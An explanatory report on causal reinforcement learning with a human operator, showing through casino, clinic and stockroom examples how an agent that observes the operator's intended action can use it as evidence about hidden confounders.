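# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning with the operator's intended actions as evidence

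## Reinforcement learning with a human operator present while it runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The term "human in the loop" usually refers to a person who helps train the agent, by demonstrating a task or correcting the agent, and leaves once it performs well. In a semi-autonomous system, the person works alongside the agent while it runs, and the agent can observe her intended action before choosing its own. Her intended action may reflect information the agent cannot sense, in which case observing it can improve the agent's decision even if the action itself would be a poor choice.

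*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) simulates a physician who measures a patient's corticosteroid level at regular visits and decides each time whether to give a drug. The patient's health also depends on mood and money, and the physician knows about both and lets them influence her decisions. The hospital wants to automate these decisions, but for privacy reasons it gives the software only the corticosteroid readings. In the simulation, the physician did worse than a coin toss, and software that ignored her did no better than the coin. Software that looked at what she was about to prescribe, and then made the final choice itself, clearly did better than both the coin and the software that ignored her.

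The physician is the operator. Her intended action, x′, is what she would do at this moment if nobody interfered, and the executed action, x, is what actually happens after the agent decides. Mood and money together form an unobserved confounder, u, which is a factor that the agent cannot observe and that affects both the operator's intention and the outcome. An experimental agent chooses using only its own observations, while a counterfactual agent also uses x′.

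"Hidden" here means hidden from the agent. The operator may see the factor, as the physician does, or she may respond to it without realizing that she is doing so or that it matters.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a shop's stockroom. Each day the manager sees whether the stockroom is full (the state) and either orders goods or doesn't (the action). By evening the shop has made a profit or it hasn't (the reward, 1 or 0). A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "order when empty". The process is Markov because the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward, regardless of how the stockroom came to be full or empty.

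Today's order changes tomorrow's stock, so we have to judge a policy by the total reward it brings over time. To keep that total finite, we multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every day of delay. With γ = 0.9, a profit today counts as 1, a profit tomorrow as 0.9, and a profit the day after as 0.81. A shop that made a profit every day would score 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The manager in the example makes a profit on a tenth of days, which gives a score of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

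The manager does so badly because a disturbance that varies from day to day influences what she orders and also determines which order would pay, in opposite directions. An agent that sees only the stock level still does quite well, because the disturbance takes the same value on nine days in ten and a fixed guess about it is usually right. By the model's equations, such an agent makes a profit on at most 82% of days, a score of 8.2. An agent that also sees the manager's intended order can deduce the disturbance exactly. It then does the opposite of what she intends, makes a profit on 90% of days and scores 9. Bareinboim and colleagues call the first agent autonomous and the second semi-autonomous. The gain from consulting the manager is modest because the disturbance was already easy to guess. The gain is much larger in the medical simulation, where mood and money are each a fair coin toss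 at every visit.

The agent often sees only part of the state, which makes its problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It must then keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the unseen part, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. In *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) treat the operator's decision as one such observation. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients are old, the software cannot observe age, and the doctor reserves one treatment for old patients. The software's belief that the next patient is old starts at 20% and rises to 100% when the doctor chooses that treatment.

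### Seeing an action, imposing it, and asking what another would have done

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses a more detailed version of that clinic as a running example. The paper describes it with a structural causal model, a set of functions that specify how each variable depends on other variables and on chance. The patient's age, u, is random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One function represents the doctor, who gives treatment 0 if u is at least 0.8 and treatment 1 otherwise. Another represents the patient's body. Under treatment 0, the patient recovers if u is below 0.4. Treatment 1 lowers that limit by an amount that Park and Lee leave unspecified. This report uses 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple, so under treatment 1 the patient recovers only if u is below 0.3.

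In this clinic, treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 for every patient whose recovery depends on the choice. A program that only observes the clinic will record that 37.5% of patients who get treatment 1 recover and that none of those who get treatment 0 do. Treatment 1 looks far better in these data because the doctor gives it to the young.

Imposing a treatment, written do(x), means, by contrast, replacing the doctor's function in the model with a constant and leaving everything else unchanged. Treatment 0 cures 40% of patients when imposed on everybody, and treatment 1 cures 30%. A randomized trial measures these cure rates, and an agent exploring on its own also learns them.

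The third question is what treatment 0 would do when the doctor is about to give the patient treatment 1 instead. Such patients have u below 0.8, and half of them have u below 0.4, so the answer is 50%.

| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among those seen to receive it | 0% | 37.5% |
| When imposed on everyone | 40% | 30% |
| When imposed on those about to get treatment 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
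| When imposed on those about to get treatment 0 | 0% | 0% |

For a single decision, the experimental agent looks for the action x with the highest E[Y | do(x)], the average outcome Y when x is imposed in every case. The counterfactual agent looks for the x with the highest E[Y_x | x′], the average outcome of x among cases in which the operator was about to do x′. It is called counterfactual because, when x and x′ differ, it evaluates an action the operator was not going to take.

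In this clinic, knowing the doctor's intended action changes the forecast but not the decision. Treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 whatever she intends, so an agent that gives it to everyone does just as well without knowing her intention. Knowing the intended action can improve the decision only where the best action differs from one intention to another. This is the case in the stockroom and in the hypothetical casino described in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), where the slot machine a gambler is inclined to play pays out least.

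The last two rows of the table also require data that hospitals do not normally collect. Outcomes under the doctor's own choices fill in only the cells where the executed action is the one she intended. The most direct way to fill in the others is counterfactual randomization, in which researchers record the intended action, then choose the executed action at random and observe the outcome of each pair. Park and Lee caution that a mathematically defined counterfactual "need not be experimentally available". This is a serious limit in medicine. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) objected early on, in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, that overruling a doctor or a patient is often impossible or unethical, so the information the counterfactual agent needs may be missing in practice.

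### Why the operator cannot simply train the agent and leave

Most research on human input concerns training. People may demonstrate a task, and the agent either copies them or infers from their behaviour the reward they seem to be pursuing (inverse reinforcement learning). They may also rate finished attempts or criticize the agent's actions as it goes along, and the agent treats the criticism as extra reward or as advice about the action itself. All these methods are meant for an agent with an incomplete model of its environment. A trainer who knows the environment better can save the agent a great deal of searching, but she is no longer needed once it has a good model.

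An agent with a complete model can still lack information it needs at run time. In their medical simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim gave the agent such a model, including every probability of recovery and of change in the corticosteroid level. The agent still did no better than chance, because the model specifies how common each mood and financial situation is in general, but not which ones apply to the current patient. More demonstrations would not have helped. The physician's intended prescription carries some of that information, so she has to tell the agent what she intends to prescribe at every visit.

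The example is extreme in that it draws the patient's socioeconomic status anew at each visit. A fixed factor would often be detectable from the patient's earlier responses, so an agent that remembered them could gradually infer the factor and rely less on the physician. The case for keeping an operator is strongest when the hidden factor changes faster than the agent can infer it. That case disappears when the operator responds only to what the agent also observes. Zhang and Bareinboim proved in 2018 that, in medical environments of this type, an autonomous agent can then replace the operator without losing reward.

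A human operator can be useful at run time for reasons other than what she knows. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate on its own under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. The operator may be better at observing or inferring the state, she may be able to do things the machine cannot, such as carrying a robot vacuum cleaner up the stairs, or she may be more skilled at something both can do. Only the first of these reasons makes her intended action a source of evidence. Zilberstein also distinguishes systems that ignore human interventions when planning from systems that take them into account, and he puts the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Mars rover Curiosity in the first group. A counterfactual agent belongs to the second group, but it plans around the operator's opinion and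 makes the final decision itself.

An agent that reads the physician's intended action x′ at every step needs her to make a decision at every step, which is much of the work that automation was meant to remove. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore let the agent switch between consulting her and acting without her, and they cap consultation at a share δ of the agent's running time, here called the consultation budget. With δ = 0.1, the agent may use her intended action for at most a tenth of that time.

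### Evidence about the world or about what the operator wants

Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the physician and the software share one reward function but observe different things. Anything the software learns from the physician's intention is therefore information about the patient.

When a pilot flies a drone with computer assistance, she knows which pad she wants to land on, but the software has to infer it, and her stick input is its best evidence. This problem is typical of shared autonomy, in which the operator's input and an agent's decision jointly determine what a machine does. One can model the pilot's goal as another hidden part of the state, and the mathematics of belief still applies. The feedback, however, is different from the medical case. The medical agent observes afterwards whether the patient did well, so it can learn from experience that this physician's choices point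 the wrong way and still use them to make better decisions. The drone's software can't tell whether a landing was good without knowing which pad the pilot intended, so it can't use the reward to check its interpretation of her input. It therefore needs some assumption about how people act on their goals, for example that they steer roughly towards them.

A real operator can supply both sorts of evidence in one movement. A pilot who veers left may want the left-hand pad, or she may have seen a cable in front of the right-hand one.

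### Origins

The idea goes back to two 2015 papers from different fields. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl worked on bandits, the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. They showed that standard algorithms can fail to learn anything useful when there is an unobserved confounder, and proposed that the agent take its own first inclination into account when choosing. Zilberstein, writing about automated planning, said that methods for planning with a person in the loop were "sorely lacking". In 2016 Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein modelled a decision process in which an agent and a human take turns in control, in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Zhang and Bareinboim combined the two lines of work in 2018, in a three-page abstract that introduced the counterfactual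 agent for sequences of decisions. The 2022 paper added fuller theory, the limit on consultation and more simulations. Robotics had its own tradition of teleoperation and shared control, which dealt more with goals than with confounders. The introduction that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee published in June 2026 includes a chapter on the subject as part of a general theory of causal reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) retells the casino example for economists. Bareinboim co-wrote all four of the main causal papers. Their case for the counterfactual agent rests on proofs and on small invented environments such as the clinic, the stockroom and the casino.

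## Why an intended action carries information: one decision

An operator's intended action can carry information that she does not know she has. A single decision with no later consequences is enough to show this. The standard example is the "greedy casino", which Bareinboim and colleagues introduced in 2015. Their gambler is both operator and agent. She notices which slot machine she is about to play, pauses, and then decides. The arithmetic is the same if a separate program watches her reach for a machine and can redirect her to the other one.

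### The greedy casino

The casino's researchers discover that they can predict which machine a customer will choose if they know both whether she is drunk and which machine is blinking. In the fuller version of the story that Bareinboim and colleagues tell in their 2026 introduction, the machines work in pairs, one blinking and one silent. Sober customers dislike attention and go to the silent machine, while drunk customers go to the blinking one. None of them knows that drink or lights affect her choice. Free drinks keep half of the customers drunk, and each machine in a pair is equally likely to be the one that blinks, regardless of the customer.

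The casino then buys machines with cameras that can tell whether a player is drunk, and it sets the chances of winning like this:

| Situation | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Customer is inclined to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, machine 2 blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, machine 1 blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, machine 2 blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, machine 1 blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

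In every row the customer is inclined towards the machine that pays less. The four situations are equally common, so customers who follow their inclination win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time. If a coin chooses, machine 1 pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% and machine 2 pays (50 + 10 + 20 + 40)/4 = 30%. Customers who do the opposite of what they feel like doing win (50 + 50 + 40 + 40)/4 = 45%. A customer could therefore double her winnings by tossing a coin and triple them by contradicting herself. (Anyone checking these figures against the 2026 text should work from its payout table. The formula for the gambler's choice appears there both with and without a negation, and one sentence gives 0.15 for a rate that the table puts at 0.3.)

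A customer who reaches for machine 1 is either sober while the machine is not blinking or drunk while it is blinking, and in both cases machine 2 pays more. We can therefore infer the combination of the two hidden facts that matters for the choice, but we can't infer either fact alone. Among customers who reach for machine 1, half are drunk, and the machine is blinking half of the time.

By the payout table, a program that could see only the lights would win 35% of the time by always choosing the blinking machine. One that could see only whether the customer was drunk would win 30%, no better than choosing at random. One that sees only which machine she is reaching for wins 45%, as much as it could win if it saw both hidden facts.

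The casino example in the 2015 paper by Bareinboim and colleagues only works if we stipulate that the agent can see neither the lights nor the drunks. As a reviewer of the paper pointed out, anybody in a real casino could look at both, and then beating 30% would be easy.

### What a trial and a bandit algorithm measure

A gambling law requires the machines to pay out on at least 30% of plays. State inspectors recruit customers at random, pay them to play a randomly chosen machine, and find that both pay out on exactly 30% of plays. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

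The inspectors' trial correctly measures how often players win at each machine when they are sent there regardless of their inclination. Of the players sent to machine 1, half were already inclined to play it, and they win 15% of the time. The other half were inclined to play machine 2, and they win 45% of the time. The average is 30%, and machine 2 has the same average for the same reason. Averaging removes the difference between the two groups at each machine, which is the information that would help a player choose.

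Standard bandit algorithms have the same problem. Bareinboim and colleagues tested four on the casino. They explore differently, but each uses past payouts to estimate which machine is better and comes to favour it. None takes the customer's inclination into account, so the payout rates of both machines settle at 30% and the algorithm picks the better machine about half of the time, however long it runs.

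Researchers measure this kind of failure as regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with the best possible play. Here the loss is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per round, or 150 wins over 1,000 rounds. In the simulations, Thompson sampling (a popular algorithm that plays each machine with the probability it assigns to that machine being the best) had an average regret of 150.47 over 1,000 rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such regret as linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm that was learning the best policy would lose less per round over time.

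The exact tie between the machines simplifies the example but isn't necessary. The 2015 paper has a second set of payout rates, called "paradoxical switching", in which machine 1 has the higher win rate in records of customers' own play (40% against 15%) and machine 2 has the higher win rate in a randomized trial (37.5% against 35%). Neither comparison leads to the best policy. Customers inclined towards machine 1 win 40% of the time there and 60% on machine 2, while customers inclined towards machine 2 win 15% there and 30% on machine 1. The best policy is therefore to give all customers the machine they aren't inclined towards, which wins 45% of the time overall. An algorithm that ignores inclinations can learn something, since the trial averages differ, but the best it can learn is to play machine 2 every time, which wins 37.5%. Over 1,000 rounds it would win 75 fewer times than the best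 policy, and Thompson sampling fell short by 83.56 wins.

### The decision rule

The remedy is the counterfactual agent's rule from the introduction, which compares the machines separately for each inclination. Given the intended action x′, the agent chooses the x that maximizes

E[Y_x | X = x′].

Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The potential outcome Y_x is the value Y would take on this occasion if somebody imposed action x. X is the action the operator takes when nobody interferes. People who are left alone do what they intend, so X can stand for both the intended action and the action in undisturbed records. Conditioning on X = x′ selects the occasions on which the operator intends x′. Y_x is then the outcome if the action on those occasions were set to x and everything else about them, including the mix of drunk and sober customers, stayed the same.

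The other two averages from the introduction are the same for both machines. E[Y | x], the average among people seen to choose x, is 0.15, and E[Y | do(x)] is 0.30. E[Y_x | X = x′] is 0.15 when x and x′ are the same machine and 0.45 when they differ, so only this average can guide the agent's choice. It is also the most detailed, because the other two follow from it. Setting x equal to x′ gives E[Y | x], and averaging over the inclinations x′ gives E[Y | do(x)].

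The rule's inventors called it the regret decision criterion in 2015, because the agent checks in advance whether it would regret following the intention. In 2026 Bareinboim and colleagues call it the counterfactual decision criterion. Medical statisticians have their own version, which Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, call a "superoptimal regime". In their example, a doctor about to decide whether to move a patient to intensive care is asked, "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient to an ICU?" The software records her answer with the patient's age, sex and test results, and bases its recommendation on all of them. In the notation used here, it maximizes E[Y_x | X = x′, l], where l is the recorded measurements.

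### Why the intention cannot hurt, and when it does not help

The best rule that uses the intended action never does worse on average than the best rule that ignores it. Take the best rule that ignores it, say "always play machine 1", and sort the occasions into groups by what the operator intended. Within each group, the rule that uses her intention picks whichever action does best in that group, so it does at least as well there as machine 1. If it does at least as well in every group, it does at least as well in total. In symbols,

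Σ P(x′) · max_x E[Y_x | X = x′] ≥ max_x Σ P(x′) · E[Y_x | X = x′],

where both sums run over the possible intentions. In the casino the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.30.

Stensrud and colleagues prove the result this way and remark that it is "not surprising", because the better rule uses more information. Bareinboim and colleagues reach it by noting that an agent that receives the intended action can ignore it, so any policy available to the experimental agent is also available to the counterfactual agent. By the same argument, the counterfactual agent's best policy is never worse than leaving the operator alone, because always doing what she intends is one of the policies it can choose.

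The two sides of the inequality are equal when the same action is best whatever the operator intends. This is always true if her intention is statistically independent of the potential outcomes, because E[Y_x | X = x′] is then the same for every x′. Without an unobserved confounder, this independence holds and the counterfactual agent has no advantage.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give an example from sport that shows what independence requires. A player close to the goal shoots if she is healthy and doesn't shoot if she is injured. Her shot goes in if she is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is healthy half the time. The coach can see where the player stands but not whether she is injured. When the coach sees her shoot, the chance of a goal is 1/2. If the coach orders a shot without knowing what she intended, it is 1/4.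 If the coach orders a shot after she has decided against one, it is 0, because her decision shows that she is injured.

If injuries did not affect the shot, all three chances would be 1/2. The coach could still infer from the player's reluctance that she is injured, but knowing this would not help predict the result. The intention therefore helps only if a hidden factor influences both the intention and the outcome.

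Even an intention that predicts the outcome may not help with the decision. In the clinic from the introduction, the doctor's intention is strong evidence about a patient's chances, yet the same treatment is at least as good as any other for every patient. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* gives a medical version of the casino example, in which rich patients always take a treatment and are healthier to begin with, while poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. A patient's inclination to take the treatment is therefore a sign of good health, but it helps in deciding who should get the treatment only if the treatment works differently in rich and poor patients.

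The inequality also assumes that the agent already knows the averages. An agent that has to learn them must estimate one for every pair of intended and executed actions. With two machines, that means four averages instead of two, and with ten machines, a hundred instead of ten. If the intention is irrelevant, dividing the data into these smaller groups only makes the agent learn more slowly. A reviewer of the 2015 paper raised this concern and asked how the method would perform on an ordinary bandit problem with the player's intuition added as an irrelevant variable.

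The approach also assumes, as Stensrud and colleagues note, that the doctor's answer agrees with what she would really have done. This assumption is less plausible after a month of being overruled than on the first day.

### Accuracy and informativeness

The gamblers in the casino are wrong every time, yet knowing their choices helps the agent as much as knowing all the hidden facts would. An agent that makes the final choice itself should judge an adviser by how much her advice improves that choice, rather than by the usual standard of how often she is right.

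Suppose machine 1 is the better machine on 90% of occasions, and the agent has this figure but no information about which occasions those are. Without advice, it always plays machine 1 and so picks the better machine 90% of the time. The table shows the effect that each of three advisers would have.

| Adviser | How often she names the better machine | How often the agent picks it, using her advice |
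|---|---|---|
| Always names machine 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Is right on 80% of occasions, whichever machine is better | 80% | 90% |
| Always names the worse machine | 0% | 100% |

The most accurate adviser is useless because the agent can always predict what she will say. The second adviser provides some information, but when she names machine 2, machine 1 is still the better choice 69% of the time, so the agent is right to stick with machine 1. Her advice would change its choice only if she were right more than 90% of the time, or less than 10%. The adviser who is always wrong is the only useful one, because the agent can choose the machine she doesn't name.

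An adviser who is always wrong is this useful only because there are two machines. With ten, her advice rules out only one, unless her mistakes follow a pattern, such as always naming the machine to the left of the best one. The decision rule can exploit such a pattern because it selects the best action under each intention. An agent that could only follow or reverse the operator's intention couldn't do this. It also couldn't follow a doctor when she intends to give one drug and overrule her when she intends to give another.

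Doctors often argue for keeping decisions in human hands because they see things the software does not. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, start from the observation that human experts can outperform the best rule learned from a large and perfectly run experiment if they have relevant information that the experiment did not record. But they also point out that in some settings the best choice is almost surely the opposite of the human's. What a doctor sees is therefore a reason to ask what she would do, but giving her the final decision requires a further argument about how well she uses that information.

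### Is the intention just another observation?

One referee of the 2015 paper objected that if the agent can measure the player's intention before she pulls the arm, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a user's age before choosing an advertisement. Algorithms for this kind of problem were already common. Bareinboim and colleagues largely conceded the point. They agreed that such algorithms can solve the casino problem by treating the intention as context, and called this "the essence of what we are proposing".

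The simulations in the 2015 paper by Bareinboim and colleagues support the referee. Over 1,000 rounds of the casino, Thompson sampling had a regret of 150.47 without the intention and 11.03 with the intention as context. The causal version had a regret of 0.94, but it also started with the payout rates of customers who had followed their own inclination, which the contextual version did not use. Plain conditioning on the intention therefore achieved over nine-tenths of the improvement, and most of the rest may well come from those initial rates.

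The counterfactual notation is optional. Stensrud and colleagues show that one can define the intention as an ordinary variable that comes just before the action and always equals it when nobody interferes. E[Y_x | X = x′] is then the average outcome of imposing action x after observing intention x′, which a contextual bandit algorithm already estimates.

Schulte and Poupart go further and argue that the extra observation adds nothing when the agent already observes every factor that affects both the acts it watches and the outcome. They prove that the probability of an outcome after a given action is then the same whether the agent sees somebody take the action, imposes it, or imposes it after seeing that somebody had chosen a different one. They expect this to hold whenever an agent learns from its own experience, because such an agent has access to the causes of its own actions.

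They apply the argument to the casino. A human gambler may not know why she wants to play a particular machine, although they think this raises deep questions about free will. A computer program is different because its interface determines what information can influence its choices. A program that can access all its inputs learns little from noticing what it was about to do.

This is a good objection to the original story if the gambler is a program consulting its own first inclination, but it doesn't carry over to a program that works with a human operator, who has eyes and a history that the program lacks. That program is in the coach's position and the operator is in the injured player's, and Schulte and Poupart's own figures show that the forecast changes once the coach knows what the player had decided. Their claim that learning from one's own experience gives correct causal estimates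 also holds in the casino, but it doesn't help there, because a program that explores the machines by itself will correctly learn that each of them pays 30%.

The referee was right that the agent is conditioning on one more observation. The causal account helps us decide whether that observation is worth collecting and what data would show its value.

On this account, a designer can decide whether to collect the operator's intentions by looking for an unobserved confounder. Asking for them wastes the operator's time if there is no confounder, and may help if there is one. A conventional trial can't settle whether it does help, because a trial that doesn't record intentions produces the same 30% for both machines whether or not players would win more by going against their intentions. The designer can look for a confounder before building anything, but this takes some knowledge of how operators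 make decisions. It is legitimate to condition on an intention because it comes before the executed action and so can't be a result of it, unlike some variables in a data set.

A contextual bandit algorithm can go wrong because of its data if nobody thinks about causes. A log of customers playing as they please can show that people who follow their inclination win 15% of the time but, like the clinic's records, it contains no cases of people acting against their inclination. A randomized trial does contain such cases, but they aren't labelled to distinguish them from the others.

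With two machines, the log and the trial together are enough to work out what each machine pays customers who were inclined to play the other one. Half of the customers are inclined to play machine 1, so its trial average of 0.30 must equal ½ × 0.15 + ½ × z, where z is what it pays customers inclined to play machine 2. This gives z = 0.45, even though nobody recorded intentions during the trial. With three machines, each machine has two such unknowns but still only one equation, so finding them without further assumptions requires counterfactual randomization.

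## Sequences of decisions: the intended action as part of the state

In the casino, a play ends when the machine pays out or fails to. But the drug a physician gives today changes the condition in which her patient returns, so an agent that can overrule her has to weigh today's result against later ones. Her intended action is still evidence, and if nothing hidden carries over from one decision to the next, the agent can use it with the standard methods for Markov decision processes by including it in the state.

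Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) set out the model in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, two years before the abstract that introduced the counterfactual agent. They explain why the result for bandits does not automatically carry over to sequences of decisions. In a bandit, a hidden factor can confound the action only with the reward, whereas in a sequence it can also confound the action with the next state. The agent in a sequence also chooses a rule that depends on the state, rather than one action to impose on everybody.

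### A Markov decision process with a hidden factor

The model is called an MDP with unobserved confounders, or MDPUC. At each step there is a state s, which the agent sees, and a hidden factor u, which it does not. Three functions describe what happens:

- the operator's intended action is x′ = f_x(s, u);
- the reward is y = f_y(s, x, u);
- the next state is s₊ = f_s(s, x, u).

The subscript plus sign marks the next step, because the prime already marks the intended action. The executed action x equals x′ if nobody interferes. At the next step the hidden factor takes a new value, u₊, drawn from the same probability distribution as u and independent of everything that happened before. The old value u can still affect the next state.

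In a particular application, u need not affect all three of the intended action, the current reward and the next state. In the medical simulation, mood and money affect the physician's intention and the patient's health today, but not the corticosteroid level at the next visit. Zhang and Bareinboim mention a job-training programme as the reverse case, in which the hidden factor links the action to the next state but not to the current reward. The casino example has no counterpart to this case. An intended action can therefore be worth knowing because it helps predict the next state, even if it predicts nothing about the current reward.

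If the agent could record u, the pair (s, u) would be an ordinary state and the problem an ordinary MDP. But the designer would have to know in advance everything that enters the operator's decision, which Zhang and Bareinboim regard as the stronger assumption. In 2016 they also presented MDPUCs and POMDPs as complementary, since a POMDP can have hidden states without any confounding. By 2022 they were treating (s, u) as the state of a POMDP. On this view, an MDPUC is the special case in which the hidden part starts afresh at each step, so the agent can learn nothing about the present value of u by remembering the past.

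### Two Markov properties

An agent has the Markov property in an environment if its current observation predicts the future as well as its whole history would. This depends on what the agent observes, so the experimental and counterfactual agents each need their own version of the property.

The experimental agent sees states and its own past actions. In an MDPUC, the current state s and the action x it is about to impose are enough to predict the reward and the next state. This is the experimental Markov property, and it lets the agent evaluate a policy π with the usual recursive formula, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

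V(s) = E[Y_x | s] + γ Σ P(s₊ | s, do(x)) · V(s₊), with x = π(s).

V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is the discount factor. The formula has the same form as in a textbook MDP, but its probabilities are those that hold when actions are imposed, not the frequencies in the operator's records.

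The counterfactual agent's history also contains every action the operator has intended. For this agent to have the Markov property, the current pair (s, x′) must predict the reward, the next state and the operator's next intention as well as the whole history would. Zhang and Bareinboim call this the counterfactual Markov property and prove that every MDPUC has it. The intention x′ is a clue to the current u, the only hidden factor that affects what happens next. Earlier intentions don't improve the prediction, because they were clues to earlier hidden factors, and any effect those factors had on the future is already visible in s.

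### Rewriting the problem as an ordinary MDP

Since (s, x′) summarizes the past, it can serve as the state of a new MDP without confounding. A designer has to specify four things to build this MDP.

1. The new state is the pair (s, x′). In the medical simulation there are two corticosteroid levels and two possible prescriptions, so there are four new states.
2. The actions are the same as before. The agent chooses the executed action x.
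3. The reward function is R(s, x′, x) = E[Y_x | s, x′], the same average that guided the agent in the casino, calculated separately for each state.
4. The transition function is T(s₊, x′₊ | s, x′, x), the probability that the next state will be s₊ and that the operator will then intend x′₊, if she now intends x′ in state s and the agent executes x.

In an MDPUC, the transition function is the product of two simpler probabilities, P(s₊ | s, x′, x) and P(x′₊ | s₊). The second describes the operator's habits, meaning how often she intends each action in each state. The agent treats her future intentions as part of the environment when it plans, which requires her habits to stay the same while the agent overrules her.

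The best policy then comes from what Bareinboim and colleagues call the augmented Bellman equation:

Q(s, x′, x) = R(s, x′, x) + γ Σ T(s₊, x′₊ | s, x′, x) · max Q(s₊, x′₊, x₊).

Q(s, x′, x) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it executes x in state s while the operator intends x′, and then makes the best choice at every later step. The sum runs over all pairs of next state and next intention. The maximum is over the next executed action x₊, which the agent chooses after seeing s₊ and x′₊. To solve the equation, the agent can start with any guess for Q, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result until the values stop changing. For each pair (s, x′), it then executes the x with the highest Q.

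In the stockroom example from the introduction, with γ = 0.9, opposing the manager every day has a Q-value of 9. Following her today, which brings a profit only 10% of the time, and opposing her from tomorrow on has a Q-value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. (Bareinboim and colleagues print 1 for this case, but that is the value of following her every day.) A single bad decision lowers the value by only 0.8 because the agent can do equally well from either stock level the next day.

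Adding the intended action to the state multiplies the number of states in the MDP by the number of actions, which is harmless with two actions but not with thousands. It also creates many more policies to choose from. A deterministic policy in the medical simulation assigns one of two treatments to each state, so there are 4 policies that use only the corticosteroid level and 16 that can also use the physician's intention. With the Bellman equation, there is no need to try them one by one.

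### Intentions that follow an override

Once the agent has overruled the operator, her next intention is a response to a situation she did not choose. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, illustrates this with a driver and a computer in the steering wheel that senses what he is about to do and can override it. Suppose the driver first sets the turn signal and then turns the wheel. If he is about to signal left and the computer signals right instead, the computer then observes how he wants to steer with the right signal on, but not how he would have steered on that occasion with the left signal on.

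Some questions therefore have no obvious experimental answer. One is what would have happened if the computer had reversed both choices on drives where the driver, left alone, would have signalled left and steered left. The computer cannot pick out those drives, because reversing the signal destroys the evidence about how he would have steered. Skalnes leaves open whether anyone can estimate the answer to such a question.

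The computer can plan without knowing what the driver would have intended had it not overridden him. Its policy responds to the steering intention he has after the override, so it needs only frequencies that it can count: how often he is about to signal left, how often he then wants to steer left after the computer has signalled right, and how often the drive ends well when the computer reverses that choice too. The transition function T likewise describes the operator's next intention after the executed action, regardless of what she would have intended without the override.

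Skalnes also states the assumptions that the computer senses the driver's decision accurately and that road conditions do not change between that decision and the computer's. If they change, the driver's intention is evidence about conditions that no longer exist.

### The medical example

The appendix of *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* has the full specification of the medical simulation. The corticosteroid level s is 0 if low and 1 if high. Mood m is 0 if good and 1 if bad, and money e is 0 if the patient is wealthy and 1 if she is poor. Both are fair coin tosses at every visit. The action is 1 for giving the drug and 0 for withholding it. The physician's rule is

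x′ = s XOR m XOR e,

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and gives 0 otherwise. The chance that the patient is healthy after the visit depends on everything except what the physician intended:

| Level | Mood and money | Physician intends | Healthy without drug | Healthy with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good mood, wealthy | No drug | 20% | 90% |
| Low | Good mood, poor | Drug | 90% | 20% |
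| Low | Bad mood, wealthy | Drug | 80% | 30% |
| Low | Bad mood, poor | No drug | 30% | 80% |
| High | Good mood, wealthy | Drug | 70% | 20% |
| High | Good mood, poor | No drug | 20% | 70% |
| High | Bad mood, wealthy | No drug | 10% | 80% |
| High | Bad mood, poor | Drug | 80% | 10% |

In every row the physician intends the worse treatment, as the gamblers did in the casino. Averaging over the rows gives the success rates of three ways of choosing:

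| Treatment the patient gets | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or no drug, imposed regardless of the physician's intention | 55% | 45% |
| The one the physician intends | 25% | 15% |
| The one she does not intend | 85% | 75% |

The drug helps half of the patients at each corticosteroid level and harms the other half, so an agent that sees only the level gets 55% or 45% today whatever it does. The two halves differ in whether m and e are equal, which they are for a wealthy patient in a good mood or a poor patient in a bad one. At a low level, patients with equal values need the drug and the others should go without it. At a high level, the reverse is true.

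The agent can tell which half a patient belongs to by combining s with x′. Because x′ = s XOR m XOR e, it follows that s XOR x′ = m XOR e, which is 0 when m and e are equal and 1 when they differ. Neither s nor x′ is enough alone. For example, if the physician intends no drug, m and e are equal in a patient with a low level and unequal in one with a high level. The agent still can't tell a wealthy patient in a good mood from a poor one in a bad mood, but it doesn't have to, since both need the same treatment.

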